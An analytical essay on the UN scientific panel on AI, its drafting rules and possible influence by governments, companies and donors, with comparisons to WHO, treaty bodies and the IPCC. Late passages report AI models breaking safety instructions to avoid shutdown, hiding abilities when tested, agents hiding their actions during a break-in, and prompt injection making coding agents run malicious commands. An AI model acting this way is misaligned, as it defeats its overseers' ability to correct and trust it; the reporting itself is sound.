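No government approves the Panel's text, so a state that wanted to change the findings would have to work through the people who write them. In 2026 the members drafted in seven small groups, looked for wording that nearly everyone could accept, and approved the whole report at the end. A member could then object but could not stop publication. A government's choice of experts therefore matters more at the start, when a handful of people decide what a chapter covers and omits. The co-chairs have described the procedure publicly, but how a government might exploit it is inference, and nobody appears to have produced evidence that China has done so.

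The members designed the procedure themselves. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest and for preparing and approving reports, as Oweke points out in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The General Assembly created no plenary for the Panel and left its working methods undefined. At the first meeting, Guterres told the members that they had a few months to establish those methods, set priorities and deliver an assessment, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This arrangement kept governments out of the rule-making, but it also lets the members change the rules as they go. They do not appear to have published the rules in full.

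### How the members wrote the 2026 report

Bengio explained the process to the Assembly on 19 June 2026, in a briefing recorded by UN Transcripts. The whole Panel chose seven themes, and each member ranked the working groups and picked the one they felt best able to contribute to. A volunteer in each group kept it on schedule, circulated drafts and raised problems at a weekly meeting of all 40 members. Bengio said these volunteers had no extra say. The members also agreed unanimously that anyone could read any group's drafts and attend any group's meetings.

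In April the panel's members met in Madrid for three days and formed an editing group with at least one volunteer from each working group. The group met weekly to make urgent editorial decisions, and any member could attend. By then most members had two or three meetings a week. The panel held more than 60 virtual meetings in all, according to its *Preliminary Report* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Ressa told journalists on 1 July that the members had written the text in about a month and a half (United Nations press briefing transcript).

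UN staff helped with the report, which lists three people from the United Nations University who gave editing and drafting support and nine rapporteurs from bodies such as the ITU, UNESCO and the UN human rights office. The three drafters answer to the Panel on content and to their university on administrative matters. At a meeting in June, Ressa said that support staff had clear and limited roles. Britain's delegate later asked how panellists and others shared the drafting, and whether the Panel would publish its methodology. Neither co-chair answered the question about publication.

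The members tried to settle disagreements as they drafted. Ressa said any member could add evidence, challenge wording or record that they could not support it. In Madrid they also considered what to do if one member's strong objection to a conclusion stalled the whole report. They decided that each member would read the finished text and give a "go" or "no-go". A "no-go" would appear as a disagreement at the end of the report but would not stop publication. Bengio said nobody had given one.

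While governments were still negotiating, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a firmer rule of approval by consensus or, if consensus failed, by a two-thirds majority, which would be 27 votes in a body of 40. Bengio spoke of including points on which "a sufficient majority" agreed and said that no one could veto what most members thought, but the Panel has no published threshold for how much support a contested sentence needs.

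Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised this gap in their paper *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, a week after the Panel's report was published. They work at Umeå University in Sweden, and Virginia Dignum had sat on the advisory body that first proposed the Panel. They objected that the report did not explain how members settled its content when they disagreed, or whether states could filter the text as they filter the IPCC's summaries. The first objection is fair, because Bengio's explanation was public but was not in the report. The answer to the second is that neither the UN nor any government approves the text. Bengio told journalists that people who had seen the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary had advised the Panel to keep science and policy separate.

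### Who applies, and whom a state puts forward

A government can influence the Panel by affecting who applies. Officials can encourage some scientists to apply, as Algeria's did, and let others know that an application would be unwelcome. The open call makes it hard for a government to force a candidate in, because each person has to apply and compete individually. But it does not help a scientist whose employer has advised against applying, and the UN would not know that the application was missing.

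The loss would matter little on many subjects. If a country's economists stay away, for example, economists from elsewhere can read the same studies. It would matter more where local knowledge is hard to replace, such as how Chinese developers test their models before release or how Chinese regulators respond when a company breaks the rules.

A government can nominate an honest expert whose field suits its interests, rather than a loyalist. A specialist in factory automation, for example, will write with authority about productivity and skills but may have little to contribute on whether people can keep control of autonomous systems. If several governments chose experts this way, the Panel would know more about AI's applications and less about its dangers, even though every member was sincere. The two Chinese members' careers fit this pattern, but so do those of many other members.

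Because of the two-seat limit and the Secretary-General's freedom to reject nominees, a government could skew its own country's contribution much more easily than the Panel's overall expertise. Readers are unlikely to notice such a skew while the nominations stay private.

### Which group a member joins

Members chose their own groups, so two from the same country could have joined the same group or groups on different subjects. The co-chairs did not tell the Assembly which members were in each group. China's delegate welcomed the division into seven groups but did not ask who was in them.

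The following illustrative example assumes that each of the 40 members joined one group, making the average group just under six people, and that the editing group had only the minimum of one person from each group.

| Stage | People | Weight of one member | Weight of two members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working group | 6 | 17% | 33% |
| Editing group | 7 | 14% | 29% |
| Final sign-off | 40 | 2.5% | 5% |

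Suppose that 38 of the panel's 40 members would accept a sentence and two would not. If both objectors are in the six-person group that drafts it and the deadline is a few weeks away, the other four may soften or drop the sentence to save time for other work. The remaining 34 members then approve a chapter without the original sentence. If the sentence survives until sign-off, the two objectors can only record their disagreement. Each objector is one of six people during drafting but one of 40 at sign-off, so an objection carries nearly seven times as much weight during drafting.

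The main protection is that the editing group let every working group see the others' draft chapters, so a member of another group could notice that the sentence had been removed and ask for it back. But the members were unpaid, had jobs and were already attending several meetings a week, so few of them can have read seven sets of drafts closely. A group can also be right to accept a minority's objection. Two members out of six who object to a weak claim are doing what reviewers should do, and their share of the vote does not show whether they had good evidence.

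Members can also affect a chapter by choosing which existing research their colleagues read. In a group of six, only one member may follow the Chinese-language literature on a subject. That member could correct a chapter that relied too heavily on American studies, but the others would find it hard to tell if that member left out something important. Bengio said that the Panel might set up a way to consult outside experts, which would let someone else who knew the literature check the selection.

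### What agreement leaves out

Ressa called the agreed text "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" as a warning to expect omissions. She told the Assembly that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. On 1 July, she told journalists that the report was "the minimum we all agree on".

The panel's members may think a danger is serious even if their report mentions it only mildly or not at all. Governments would therefore be misusing the report if they treated it as a complete list of risks.

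Ressa's description is slightly too simple. The members state that the report represents a "broad consensus" and that nobody has to endorse every point, so some sentences must go further than some members would have gone alone. The text is closer to what most members could accept than to a minimum that all 40 share. Negotiation also tempers claims about AI's benefits, as well as its risks. A member who expected AI to transform farming in poor countries may have had to accept a more cautious sentence, and for that member the report gives only a minimum account of the opportunities. Ressa, who works on disinformation, described the risks because they are what worries her.

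A panel that works by consensus would cut claims its members could not agree on, even if no government had any interest in the result. A government's choice of expert would matter if the cuts consistently favoured that government, for example by removing criticism of it or comparisons in which its country did badly. Readers would struggle to notice this because they see only the final text.

The right to record dissent is more useful to a member who objects to something in the report than to one who objects to an omission. A member whose good paragraph was cut three weeks earlier has to decide whether to say "no-go" to a text they otherwise support, and most people would let it pass. Ressa said that dissent "stays visible" during drafting, but she was describing what colleagues could see.

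*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) gives an example of what a search for neutral wording can remove. The Panel's members define AI systems broadly as machines that perceive, learn and act, and that infer from inputs how to produce outputs. Salvaggio traces this to definitions from the OECD and the EU's AI Act, and argues that successive versions have pushed designers and developers out of view. Policies built on the Panel's wording could then overlook the people responsible, though he acknowledges that the members also called design and deployment decisions the primary drivers of harm. He blames no government for the omission, and the companies it might help are not all in one country. The example shows that an agreed text can favour someone's interests even if nobody asked for that.

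Tucker and colleagues propose that the Panel set out competing views, with the evidence for each and a stated level of confidence. This would reduce the pressure to delete disputed findings, since a group could publish them as disputed. It could also help a member acting for a government to get a poorly supported view published beside a strong one. The Panel would need to judge views by their evidence, not by how firmly a member insists on them.

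### Fear of consequences at home

Panel members who depend on a government can be careful without being told to, because they can guess which findings would cause trouble. They might leave a subject to others or keep quiet when a colleague proposes softer wording. This form of influence is the hardest to detect because neither the government nor the member has to say anything.

Panel members have the legal status of UN "experts on mission", and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. A 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities also protects such experts from legal proceedings over what they say or write on a mission. These protections address overt pressure, but not subtler kinds, such as withholding a scientist's grant the following year.

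Secrecy probably does more to protect experts from retaliation. Ressa told the Assembly that the Panel has confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who can see its documents and attend its meetings. Officials cannot punish an expert for defending an unwelcome paragraph if they don't know who defended it.

Critics such as Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish meeting summaries and records of its deliberations. These could show the authorities in Beijing or Moscow exactly who had argued for what, which is a greater risk for members who live there than for a professor in Vienna or Santiago, who would face minor embarrassment at worst. The Panel could avoid the problem by publishing the arguments and its reasons for accepting or rejecting them, without names.

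The sign-off has a similar weakness. If a dissent at the end of the report carries the member's name, officials who dislike a finding can check whether their own national objected to it. A member might then record a dissent as protection, or have to explain why they did not. This was not a visible problem in 2026, when there were no dissents, but it could become one if a later report dealt with a particular country at length.

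### The power to renew or end the Panel

Governments have the most control over the Panel as an institution. The Assembly's review of the Panel's future could begin only a few months after the first full annual report, and well before the members' terms end. Members who care about the institution might not want to offend a large group of states at that time.

Panel members' fixed terms give them some protection, because the resolution has no procedure for recalling a member whose findings annoy a government. Fixed terms help less against a threat to the whole Panel, since members might soften a passage to save it even if they had no wish to serve again. China seems an unlikely source of such a threat at present, since it has praised the Panel and wants the UN to lead on AI. The United States has already voted against the Panel's membership, so a milder report would probably not win it over.

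A different Secretary-General will draw up the next list of members. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that Guterres is stepping down after a decade, and they call building on the preliminary report a key task for his successor. They work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that suggested an international panel in 2023. If the Assembly keeps the present rules, the successor will decide how much weight "due consideration" carries in the 2029 list.

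China has a say in who becomes Secretary-General. The Security Council recommends a candidate to the General Assembly, and any of the Council's five permanent members (China, Britain, France, Russia and the United States) can veto one. The choice depends on far more than a scientific panel, but the veto gives only these five countries a more direct way to influence the panel's membership than anything in the resolution.

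### Companies and donors

Companies, like governments, have an interest in the findings. Four panel members work mainly for large American technology companies, and two are Chinese nationals. In the illustrative example above, four people in four different groups would cover more than half of the subject areas, each with a sixth of the weight in their own group.

Companies would have influence even if none of their employees sat on the Panel. Oweke writes that industry pays for much of AI research and so steers it towards commercial uses and away from studying its effects on society. Ressa told journalists that developers can see how their systems behave in the real world, while everyone else sees only what developers choose to share. Tucker and colleagues find this influence in the Panel's report. Its members warn that companies often assess the safety of their own products, yet the members'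 own claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers or groups close to them. Recusal rules cannot fix this, and the Panel could deal with it only by stating where each piece of evidence came from and how much the Panel had discounted it.

Panel members must disclose conflicts of interest involving either companies or governments. In June, the EU's delegate asked how the Panel handles such conflicts, naming national research institutes alongside technology companies and AI laboratories. Ressa replied that members openly raise any concern about undue influence among themselves. The public cannot see members' declarations.

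Some other bodies are more open. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of individual experts' declarations, and that the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports. The IPCC keeps its declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish each member's declaration and set up its own committee, with rules on when a member should withdraw from a discussion. Publication would help more with commercial conflicts than political ones, because a form can list shares, a consulting contract or a provincial government's funding of someone's institute, but not what that person is afraid to write.

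In the preliminary report, the Panel's secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of a philanthropic group founded by eBay's creator, Pierre Omidyar, and says the Panel could not have done its work without them. China was not among the donors. The report does not give the amounts, separate money from help in kind, or state any conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture, but they find it awkward that a body worried about the concentration of AI power depends on three rich countries and a fund built on technology wealth. They recommend pooling contributions so that no donor's money goes to a particular output.

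A grant does not always lead to agreement. Tech Policy Press, which published their criticism, disclosed beneath the article that it had also received money from the Omidyar Network.

A more serious allegation came in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times, that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. According to the full headline, which names OpenAI and Anthropic, the UN acknowledged "conflicts". That word could describe an interest that a member had properly declared, which the rules anticipate, or one that should have kept someone out of a discussion. An acknowledgement of either strengthens the case for publishing the declarations but does not show that anyone changed a finding.

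The best evidence against industry influence is the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published four days earlier. It covers the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, a subject that a panel wanting to please AI companies would hardly have chosen first. The panel concluded that the incident showed neglect of basic cybersecurity. More seriously, it found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

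The brief is only a partial test. None of the four company employees works for OpenAI, although one works for Microsoft, which has invested heavily in it, and it is easier to criticize a rival than an employer. The influence that Tucker and colleagues suspect also would not make the Panel gentler, since a donor who funds research on extreme risks could be content with a severe brief on OpenAI. They observe that the Panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of its most prominent members, and that it gives everyday harms less space. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they want to know how the Panel ranked its priorities.

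Influence from industry is easier to document from public records than influence from states, because employers, donors and sources of evidence can be identified. Industry's influence is not necessarily larger, since a government can affect more of a scientist's life than an employer can. In China's case, the most likely effects are modest. The Panel may lack inside knowledge of how China manages frontier AI risk, and it may use gentler wording when it discusses China. Publishing declarations of interest would help with company influence but do little about either of these effects.

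## What has happened when governments chose the experts in other international bodies?

The Panel has published too little to show whether a government's choice of experts changes its findings, so the evidence must come from older bodies. The closest comparison is the World Health Organization's (WHO) work on the origins of Covid-19. Chinese scientists took part, the Chinese government had a lot at stake, and the members served in a personal capacity, as the Panel's do. UN human rights committees are further from the Panel's subject, but researchers have studied how independent their members are. The climate and biodiversity panels have a government approval step that the Panel lacks.

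| Body | Who chooses the experts | Main evidence | Who controls the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-China joint study, 2021 | WHO chose the foreign half and China raised no objection; the other half were Chinese | Studies by Chinese researchers | The joint team |
| WHO advisory group (SAGO), since 2021 | WHO, after an open call | Published research and whatever governments share | The members write; WHO decides whether to publish |
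| UN human rights committees | Each state nominates its own nationals; the states in the treaty elect them | Country reviews and individual complaints | The members |
| Climate panel (IPCC) | Governments and observer organisations nominate; the IPCC's bureau selects | Published research | Authors write the chapters; governments approve the summary line by line |
| The Panel | The Secretary-General proposes, with due consideration to state nominations; the Assembly appoints | Published research | The 40 members |

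### The joint study of 2021

In May 2020 WHO's member states asked it to help find the animal source of the virus that causes COVID-19 and its route into people. That July, WHO and China agreed that Chinese scientists would begin the first studies and that an international team would help analyse them. WHO picked ten foreign experts after considering both applicants and government nominees. It sent the list to Beijing on 30 September, and two weeks later the Chinese government replied that it had "no objection", according to WHO (2021). Seven more people from WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health brought the foreign side to 17, and China also had 17. All members served in a personal capacity, and their views counted equally.

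The Chinese side had more influence than half the seats would suggest, because Chinese researchers had produced most of the data. The foreign experts spent 28 days in Wuhan, the first 14 in quarantine, reviewing results that their hosts presented. For example, staff at 233 health institutions had searched 76,253 medical records from October and November 2019 for early cases. They found 92 possible cases, and further tests and clinical review ruled out all of them. The foreign experts requested new analyses. According to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), the joint team agreed that the search should be repeated because it had relied on early definitions of the disease.

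When the joint report came out in March 2021, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that China had not given the team raw data in some areas. The next day, a Reuters reporter asked Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side, about this at a press conference. According to the transcript, China's National Health Commission's *WHO-convened Global Study of the Origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2021), Liang replied that both sides had worked from the same database, although Chinese law stopped anyone from taking away or photographing some of the data. Both accounts can be true, because foreign scientists could look at a database in Wuhan but have no way to check it afterwards.

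The team then rated four possible origins on a five-step scale. It called an intermediate animal host "likely to very likely", direct infection from the original host "possible to likely", frozen food "possible" and a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Peter Ben Embarek, the WHO scientist who led the foreign side, later told Danish television that his Chinese colleagues had resisted including a laboratory leak at all, according to South China Morning Post's *WHO denies shift on Covid-19 origin probe*. International Business Times reported from the same interview that two days before the mission ended they agreed to discuss it, on condition that the team recommended no specific studies of it.

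The interviewer asked whether the Chinese side had required the words "extremely unlikely". Ben Embarek answered that "it was the category we chose to put it in at the end, yes". He could have meant that the Chinese side demanded the phrase, or only that the team settled on it. WHO responded that the interview contained nothing new and did not change its position.

Chinese institutions controlled the data and Chinese members held half the seats on the team that drafted the report, and both facts shaped this result. Liang also said the report could come out only after the joint group of Chinese and foreign experts approved it, which in practice gave each side a veto. The Panel drafts by agreement too, but Chinese nationals hold 5% of its seats and no member can block publication.

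The Chinese experts accepted a conclusion that was not the best one for Beijing. They signed a ranking that put an animal host ahead of frozen food, although frozen food was the easiest way to place the origin abroad, since the Wuhan market linked to many early cases had suppliers in 20 countries. The concession was small, because an infected animal could also have come from another country, and Liang stressed that none of the four explanations pointed to a particular place.

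### The advisory group that followed

Later in 2021 WHO set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), which was not split into national halves. Under the *Terms of Reference for the Scientific Advisory Group* (2021), WHO selects the members after an open call, and they may not take instructions from any government. They normally decide by consensus, but if they cannot, their reports have to reflect minority opinions. WHO can end a member's appointment and can decide not to publish a report, powers the UN does not have over the Panel.

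WHO put forward 26 of 700 applicants and invited public comments for two weeks, according to *New WHO group to look into pandemic origins* (Thacker, 2021). Health Policy Watch reported that US Right to Know, an American campaign group, objected to ten of them, six only because they had worked on the joint study. WHO appointed all six, including Yang Yungui of the Beijing Institute of Genomics, who had headed the Chinese side's molecular biology group.

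In its first report, in June 2022, SAGO called for further study of a possible laboratory accident. Yang of China, Vladimir Dedkov of Russia and Carlos Morel of Brazil disagreed. The main text kept the proposed studies, and a footnote recorded the three members' view that no new evidence had appeared to question the 2021 conclusion (quoted in Fletcher, 2022, *New WHO Report Affirms Need to Study SARS-CoV2 Lab Leak Theory*). By Ben Embarek's account, Chinese scientists with half the seats had kept such studies out of the joint report a year earlier.

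The dissenters' position matched that of the Chinese government, which has not given WHO the laboratory information it asked for. But WHO chose these scientists itself, so state nomination cannot explain the footnote. Yang and Dedkov were also defending a study they had worked on. This does not fully explain the dissent, because at least four other SAGO members who had worked on the study did not join them, and Morel, who did, came from a country with no expert on the joint team. Yang's job at a state institute may also have influenced him.

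SAGO's final assessment came out on 27 June 2025. It called an animal origin the best-supported explanation and said a laboratory accident could be neither ruled out nor proven. WHO listed 23 authors. Yang, Dedkov, Morel and a fourth member, Sowath Ly of the Institut Pasteur in Cambodia, had asked WHO to leave their names off. Morel had also resigned from SAGO on 13 June. The footnote that reports the requests and the resignation gives no reasons.

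Marietjie Venter, the South African virologist who chaired SAGO, said the group had not reached a consensus, according to ASCP's *WHO Expert Group Unable To Determine Consensus Answer On COVID-19's Origin* (2025). The four absences did not stop publication, and in 2026, 23 of the 27 original members restated the findings in Nature's *COVID's origins*. But Beijing can now point out that no scientist based in China put their name to the assessment. The Panel's members could do something similar at their final sign-off, and the same proportion of a 40-member body would be about six people.

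Governments did more damage by withholding evidence. SAGO's members received no raw data, although WHO had asked China, Germany and the United States for information. According to WHO (2025), China did not share hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety at the city's laboratories. Tedros said other governments had not shared their intelligence reports either, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*.

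Chinese institutions cooperated in part. Several gave presentations to SAGO, and Chinese scientists tested 43,850 stored blood samples from Wuhan and reported no antibodies to the virus from before December 2019. But without the laboratory records, the members could not assess the second main explanation. China's member of SAGO had only been able to add a footnote, while the Chinese government's refusal to share the records left the central question open.

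The Panel shares this weakness, since it too depends on what companies and governments publish. China held most of the evidence about the first Covid-19 cases, whereas companies in several countries build frontier AI, so the Panel could learn about loss of control from an American incident. But it depends on Chinese disclosure almost as much as SAGO did to find out how Chinese developers and regulators manage that risk.

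WHO's *Public notice of proposed second term members* (April 2026) lists 24 proposed members for SAGO. Eight of them had signed the 2025 assessment. None of the 24 works in mainland China or Russia, although Leo Poon is a professor in Hong Kong. WHO did not name the unsuccessful applicants, so it is unclear whether any scientists from the mainland applied. The Panel could also lose its Chinese members in 2029, because the resolution guarantees no country a seat.

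### Human rights committees elected by states

Each of the main UN human rights treaties has a committee of experts, known as a treaty body, that monitors whether states comply. Governments have far more control over who sits on these committees than over who sits on the Panel. *How independent are independent human rights experts?*, a post from the Swiss think tank foraus, explains that states nominate their own nationals and all the states in the treaty then elect the members. If nomination alone made experts obey their governments, we would expect to see it in these committees.

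However, the best-known study, Carraro's *Electing the Experts* (2019), concluded that the committees' independence and expertise were "surprisingly high" for bodies with such political elections. Carraro used a survey and 40 interviews to examine the formal and informal ways in which states pick members, and relied largely on the opinions of people involved in the process. In her summary for Maastricht University, *When states elect the experts*, she writes that most of them found the committees satisfactory.

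A reputation for independence is useful evidence, but colleagues might not notice a member who kept quiet whenever an awkward subject came up. Carraro's interviewees also saw academics as more objective than people with close ties to a government, and she found that such differences damage a whole committee's credibility. Britain advertised vacancies in major newspapers, while other governments were less open about how they found candidates.

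Carraro's main explanation is that committees decide by consensus, which filters out one member's bias. Her example is Ahmed Fathalla, a former Egyptian ambassador who chaired the Human Rights Committee in 2018, when it adopted guidance on the right to life. At the time, he made anti-abortion statements that contradicted part of the guidance. She thinks his opinions were probably a minority view and were dropped during drafting. The Panel also seeks agreed wording, which should protect it in a similar way but also lead to the omissions that Ressa warned about.

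Members' votes are better evidence than their reputations because they show what members did. The Human Rights Committee also rules on individuals' complaints against states. Shikhelman's *Geopolitics and Culture in the United Nations Human Rights Committee* used hand-coded data on members' votes and backgrounds and found some geographical and political patterns. Shikhelman's *Diversity and Decision-Making* (2017) found the strongest pattern in immigration cases, where members from Western countries tended to side with states from their own regions. On most issues, a member's background had no significant influence.

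Shikhelman then tested whether members' decisions reflected their home countries' records on rights. Her working paper (Shikhelman 2023) described a theory that experts act partly as agents of the states that appointed them, and so favour the rights those states already respect. *Voting Patterns and Diversity of Backgrounds* (Shikhelman 2025) found no strong evidence of this. Members from countries with a poor record on a right did not clearly vote against people who claimed it. Many nominated experts must therefore have departed from their own governments' practice.

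The exception was members from OECD countries, who were more likely than others to vote for the state, especially in immigration and asylum cases. Shikhelman suggests that they may at times have been protecting their countries' interests. The clearest sign of national loyalty in this research therefore comes mostly from rich democracies. The way members were selected may have caused it, but experts from those countries may also share their societies' views on immigration without any pressure. Panel members are also selected, but they do not judge individual states, so they have fewer direct chances to defend their own. A researcher could not repeat Shikhelman's test on the Panel, because it keeps its members' positions confidential.

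Kahn-Nisser (2018) found a different kind of influence in the Committee against Torture. Using regressions on the committee's published conclusions about countries, she found that states which voted more often with the United States in the General Assembly received milder criticism. She attributes this to the committee's attention to the interests of the UN's largest donor. The study does not show that any member deliberately favored the United States, and it links the milder criticism to money and alliances rather than to who nominated the members. The Panel could be influenced in the same way because it also depends on UN funds and donors.

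### Nomination and approval in the climate and biodiversity panels

In the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, governments nominate authors at the start of an assessment and approve the summary for policymakers at the end. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* (2025) reports that 782 authors worked on an IPCC assessment that covered 66,000 articles and drew almost 200,000 review comments. Every government then had to accept each line of the summary.

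Researchers have written more about approval than about nomination. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* describes the IPCC's process as scientifically independent except at that final stage. One chapter of a 2013 report had adopted the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide people can emit while keeping warming below a chosen level. When delegates met that September to approve the summary, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, according to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea entered the IPCC's reports. Critics objected that a key figure focused entirely on carbon dioxide and ignored other greenhouse gases.

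The passage was reportedly the last that delegates approved, but it stayed in. The authors had expected trouble because of review comments and rumours, and had prepared the chapter's text with that in mind. The approval process therefore affected the report before any delegate saw the final draft. In this case it seems to have made the authors more careful, but in another it could lead them to leave a point out.

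Chinese scientists and their own government's delegates were on opposite sides of this dispute. Xuejie Gao was a lead author of the chapter, and Qin Dahe, whom China had nominated, co-chaired the working group responsible for the whole report. They may not have argued for the carbon budget themselves, but both put their names to a text that included it. If nomination had given Beijing control of the authors, its delegates would have had less reason to object at the end. One episode cannot show that nomination never matters, but here China applied its pressure at the approval stage, which the Panel does not have.

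*A simple climate change model for the concerned public* (2026) argues that the IPCC leans conservative partly because its scientists avoid public disagreement, leave out the highest estimates and risk less damage to their reputations by underestimating. It treats government lobbying as a separate cause. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and the IPCC has also erred the other way. Its 2007 report wrongly predicted that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear within 25 years. If the argument is right, however, the Panel will produce cautious findings even if governments have no role in approving them.

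Approval also benefits the science, because governments that have accepted a summary line by line agree to treat it as definitive, which makes it harder for them to disown. But the process is slow. Even an IPBES assessment, which is quicker than the IPCC's, takes about three years. Tony Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that approval at the IPCC has also become harder as climate change has become more politicised. China's delegates cannot delay or reword the AI panel's findings, but they have not agreed to them either, so Beijing can ignore them with few consequences.

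## Does the panel's first report show signs of state influence?

The Panel's preliminary report of 1 July 2026 shows few signs of Chinese influence. Its members described AI surveillance as a present danger and warned about loss of control in stronger terms than the Safety Report did. They did not mention American export controls, which Beijing would probably have liked them to criticise. But they left China out of their summary of a study that examines Chinese state media in detail. The passage that looks most like national promotion is praise for a Russian product.

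If a government had influenced the report, the text would likely describe findings more softly than the cited research supports, omit subjects awkward for that government, or praise its policies and companies. The 2026 Safety Report offers a rough comparison, but agreement between the two reports proves little because they are not independent.

### What the Panel found

The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is just under 60 pages long and has 386 references. Its first finding is that AI capabilities are growing faster than researchers can measure them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The panel also cited a study in which the length of software tasks that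 leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

The panel's first report treats deception as something that models already do. In laboratory tests, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, so they could hide a dangerous ability from evaluators.

A few companies in two countries build most of the notable AI models. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 of these models, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91% of them. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%.

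Most other countries are users of AI. A quarter of the world's people are offline, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Models work well in only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The members argued that access alone does not fix these problems. AI helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease, and this saved patients' sight because a care network already existed to treat them.

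The Panel called AI agents, which can use software and carry out tasks with little supervision, a "governance step change". Agents can speed up science, but they are easy to hijack. In one study, attackers hid instructions in documents and code that coding agents read and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

On information and human rights, the members reported that extra training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and that false claims were as persuasive as true ones. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes.

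### Surveillance, censorship and state media

The members wrote without hedging that AI has expanded the capacity to monitor whole populations, and that governments and businesses can use it for "societal control". But they named no country as an example, and none of the sources they cited for these passages has China in its title. They did not discuss censorship as such, although they listed freedom of expression and access to information among the rights that AI can threaten.

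The report's warnings about authoritarianism are aimed mainly at companies. It says that the concentration of computing power and data in a few firms and countries creates a risk of authoritarianism. It cites two works for this, neither of which Beijing would have much reason to object to: an article on Big Tech and "technofascism" by Mark Coeckelbergh, the Panel's Belgian member, and *Technofeudalism*, a book by the Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis.

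The strongest evidence of softening is the report's wording on state media. The Panel wrote that state control of the media "might" shape what AI models produce, and cited a study across 37 countries in which models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably. That study, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), concluded that government control of the media already influences models through the text they learn from.

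The Panel's summary left out the role of language and the evidence from China. In the 37-country comparison, models were more favourable to governments when answering in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Waight and colleagues acknowledged that this result is only a correlation, so they used a case study of China's media to show how the influence works. They also found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. "Might" is a fair word for the correlation alone, but too weak for the whole study.

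The executive summary leaves out surveillance and state media. When the UN released the report, its page for the Panel offered the full text in English and French, but only the summary in Chinese, Arabic, Russian and Spanish, so someone reading in Chinese would have missed both passages. This is weak evidence of Chinese pressure, because the summary also leaves out open-weight models, a subject on which the members praised Chinese developers.

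The Safety Report is little help as a comparison here, since Bengio and his co-writers stopped covering privacy in 2026.

### Harms without names

The omission of China looks less suspicious because the members seldom named any country or company when they described a harm. Readers can often find the name in the reference list.

| Subject | What the Panel wrote | What the references identify |
|---|---|---|
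| AI models and state media | A study across 37 countries | A study with a detailed case on China |
| Fake voice calls telling people not to vote | A clone of "a sitting Head of State" | Joe Biden, in the New Hampshire primary |
| Election posts that favoured one candidate | "The platform" disputed the findings | TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese |
| AI decisions and access to justice | Many systems lack transparency | At least 14 wrongful arrests in the United States after police used facial recognition |
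| An AI health assistant | Part of "a national digital health application" | A product of Sber Health, in Russia |

The report treats American cases as discreetly as Chinese ones. A general reluctance to embarrass member states, which is common in UN documents, explains this better than pressure from one government. The drawback is that governments that control their media closely, or whose police make wrongful arrests, can read the report without seeing themselves identified in it.

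The passage on the health assistant is different because it is praise. The members reported that the assistant was 93% accurate in sorting patients, compared with 85% for "a comparable foreign solution". Their source is a trade-magazine article about the assistant. It runs on GigaChat, an AI model from Sberbank, where the Panel's Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, works. The members also listed GigaChat among the world's open-weight models.

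Nobody outside the Panel knows who proposed the example. Members' own research appears throughout the references, which is normal when experts write about their fields. A product made by a member's employer needs more care, and here a reader would have to check reference 184 to discover the connection. No comparable passage promotes a product of either Chinese member's institution. The members did praise the Qwen models made by Alibaba, which Wang Jian has ties to, but they named the models openly.

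### Loss of control

The Panel wrote that the risk of losing control of AI agents grows significantly as people give them more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot manage that risk adequately. It found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that some do not.

Bengio and colleagues were more cautious in February. They wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, and that models showed the relevant behaviour mostly in laboratory tests, where they usually failed in basic ways or were caught. They argued that in a severe case, a system would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an opportunity to do so. They also reported that some experts consider human extinction plausible while others dismiss it.

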